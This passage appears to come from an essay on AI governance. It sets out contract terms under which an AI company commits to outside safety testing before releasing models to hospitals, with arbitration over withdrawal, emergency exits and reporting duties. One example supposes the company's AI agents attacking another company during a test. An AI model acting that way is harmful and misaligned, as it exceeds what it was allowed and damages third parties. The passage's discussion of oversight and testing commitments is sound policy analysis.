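3. If the association objects within thirty days, an arbitrator whom both sides chose when they signed will decide whether A has a good reason. A good reason is an unexpected change that makes the commitment harmful or useless. Cost, delay and competition are not enough by themselves. A stays bound until the arbitrator decides.
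4. If a test is putting people in danger, A may stop it at once, but may not release the model until testing is complete. If waiting for the tests would put people in danger, A may release the model and must start the tests within thirty days. In either case, A will tell the association the same day.
5. A will publish the start and end dates of every test. If A breaks these terms, the arbitrator may order it to withdraw the model until outside testers have finished.

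Suppose A gives notice on 1 March because it is behind schedule. The association objects, and the arbitrator rejects A's reason, so A must keep testing. If A instead gives notice because somebody has invented a better test that takes an hour, the association may well not object, and the old commitment ends on 30 May. In both cases, the hospitals have time to prepare.

The fourth term covers emergencies that can't wait for an arbitrator. If A's new model fixes a flaw that criminals are using to break into hospitals, A can release the model immediately and test it afterwards. If A's agents start attacking another company during a test, A can stop the test without breaking its commitment. A has to report each emergency to the association, so inventing one would risk an order to withdraw the model.

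These exits also give A less reason to refuse to sign or to ask for vague wording, because the commitment will last at most three years and A can withdraw earlier if the tests turn out to do more harm than good. A company that wants its duties to depend on its rivals' conduct could write those conditions into the third term, where its customers would see them before relying on the promise.

Three years may still be too long in this industry, since Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in less time. The clause restricts only changes that end or weaken the commitment, so A could improve its tests as often as it liked. But A and the association would sometimes disagree about what counts as an improvement, so they would need an arbitrator who understood the tests and could decide quickly.

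If B and C wanted similar terms, each could sign its own contract with the association. No rival would then need to approve A's withdrawal, and A would not have to rely on a competitor to enforce B's promise. The companies should still choose their testing periods separately to avoid an antitrust claim.
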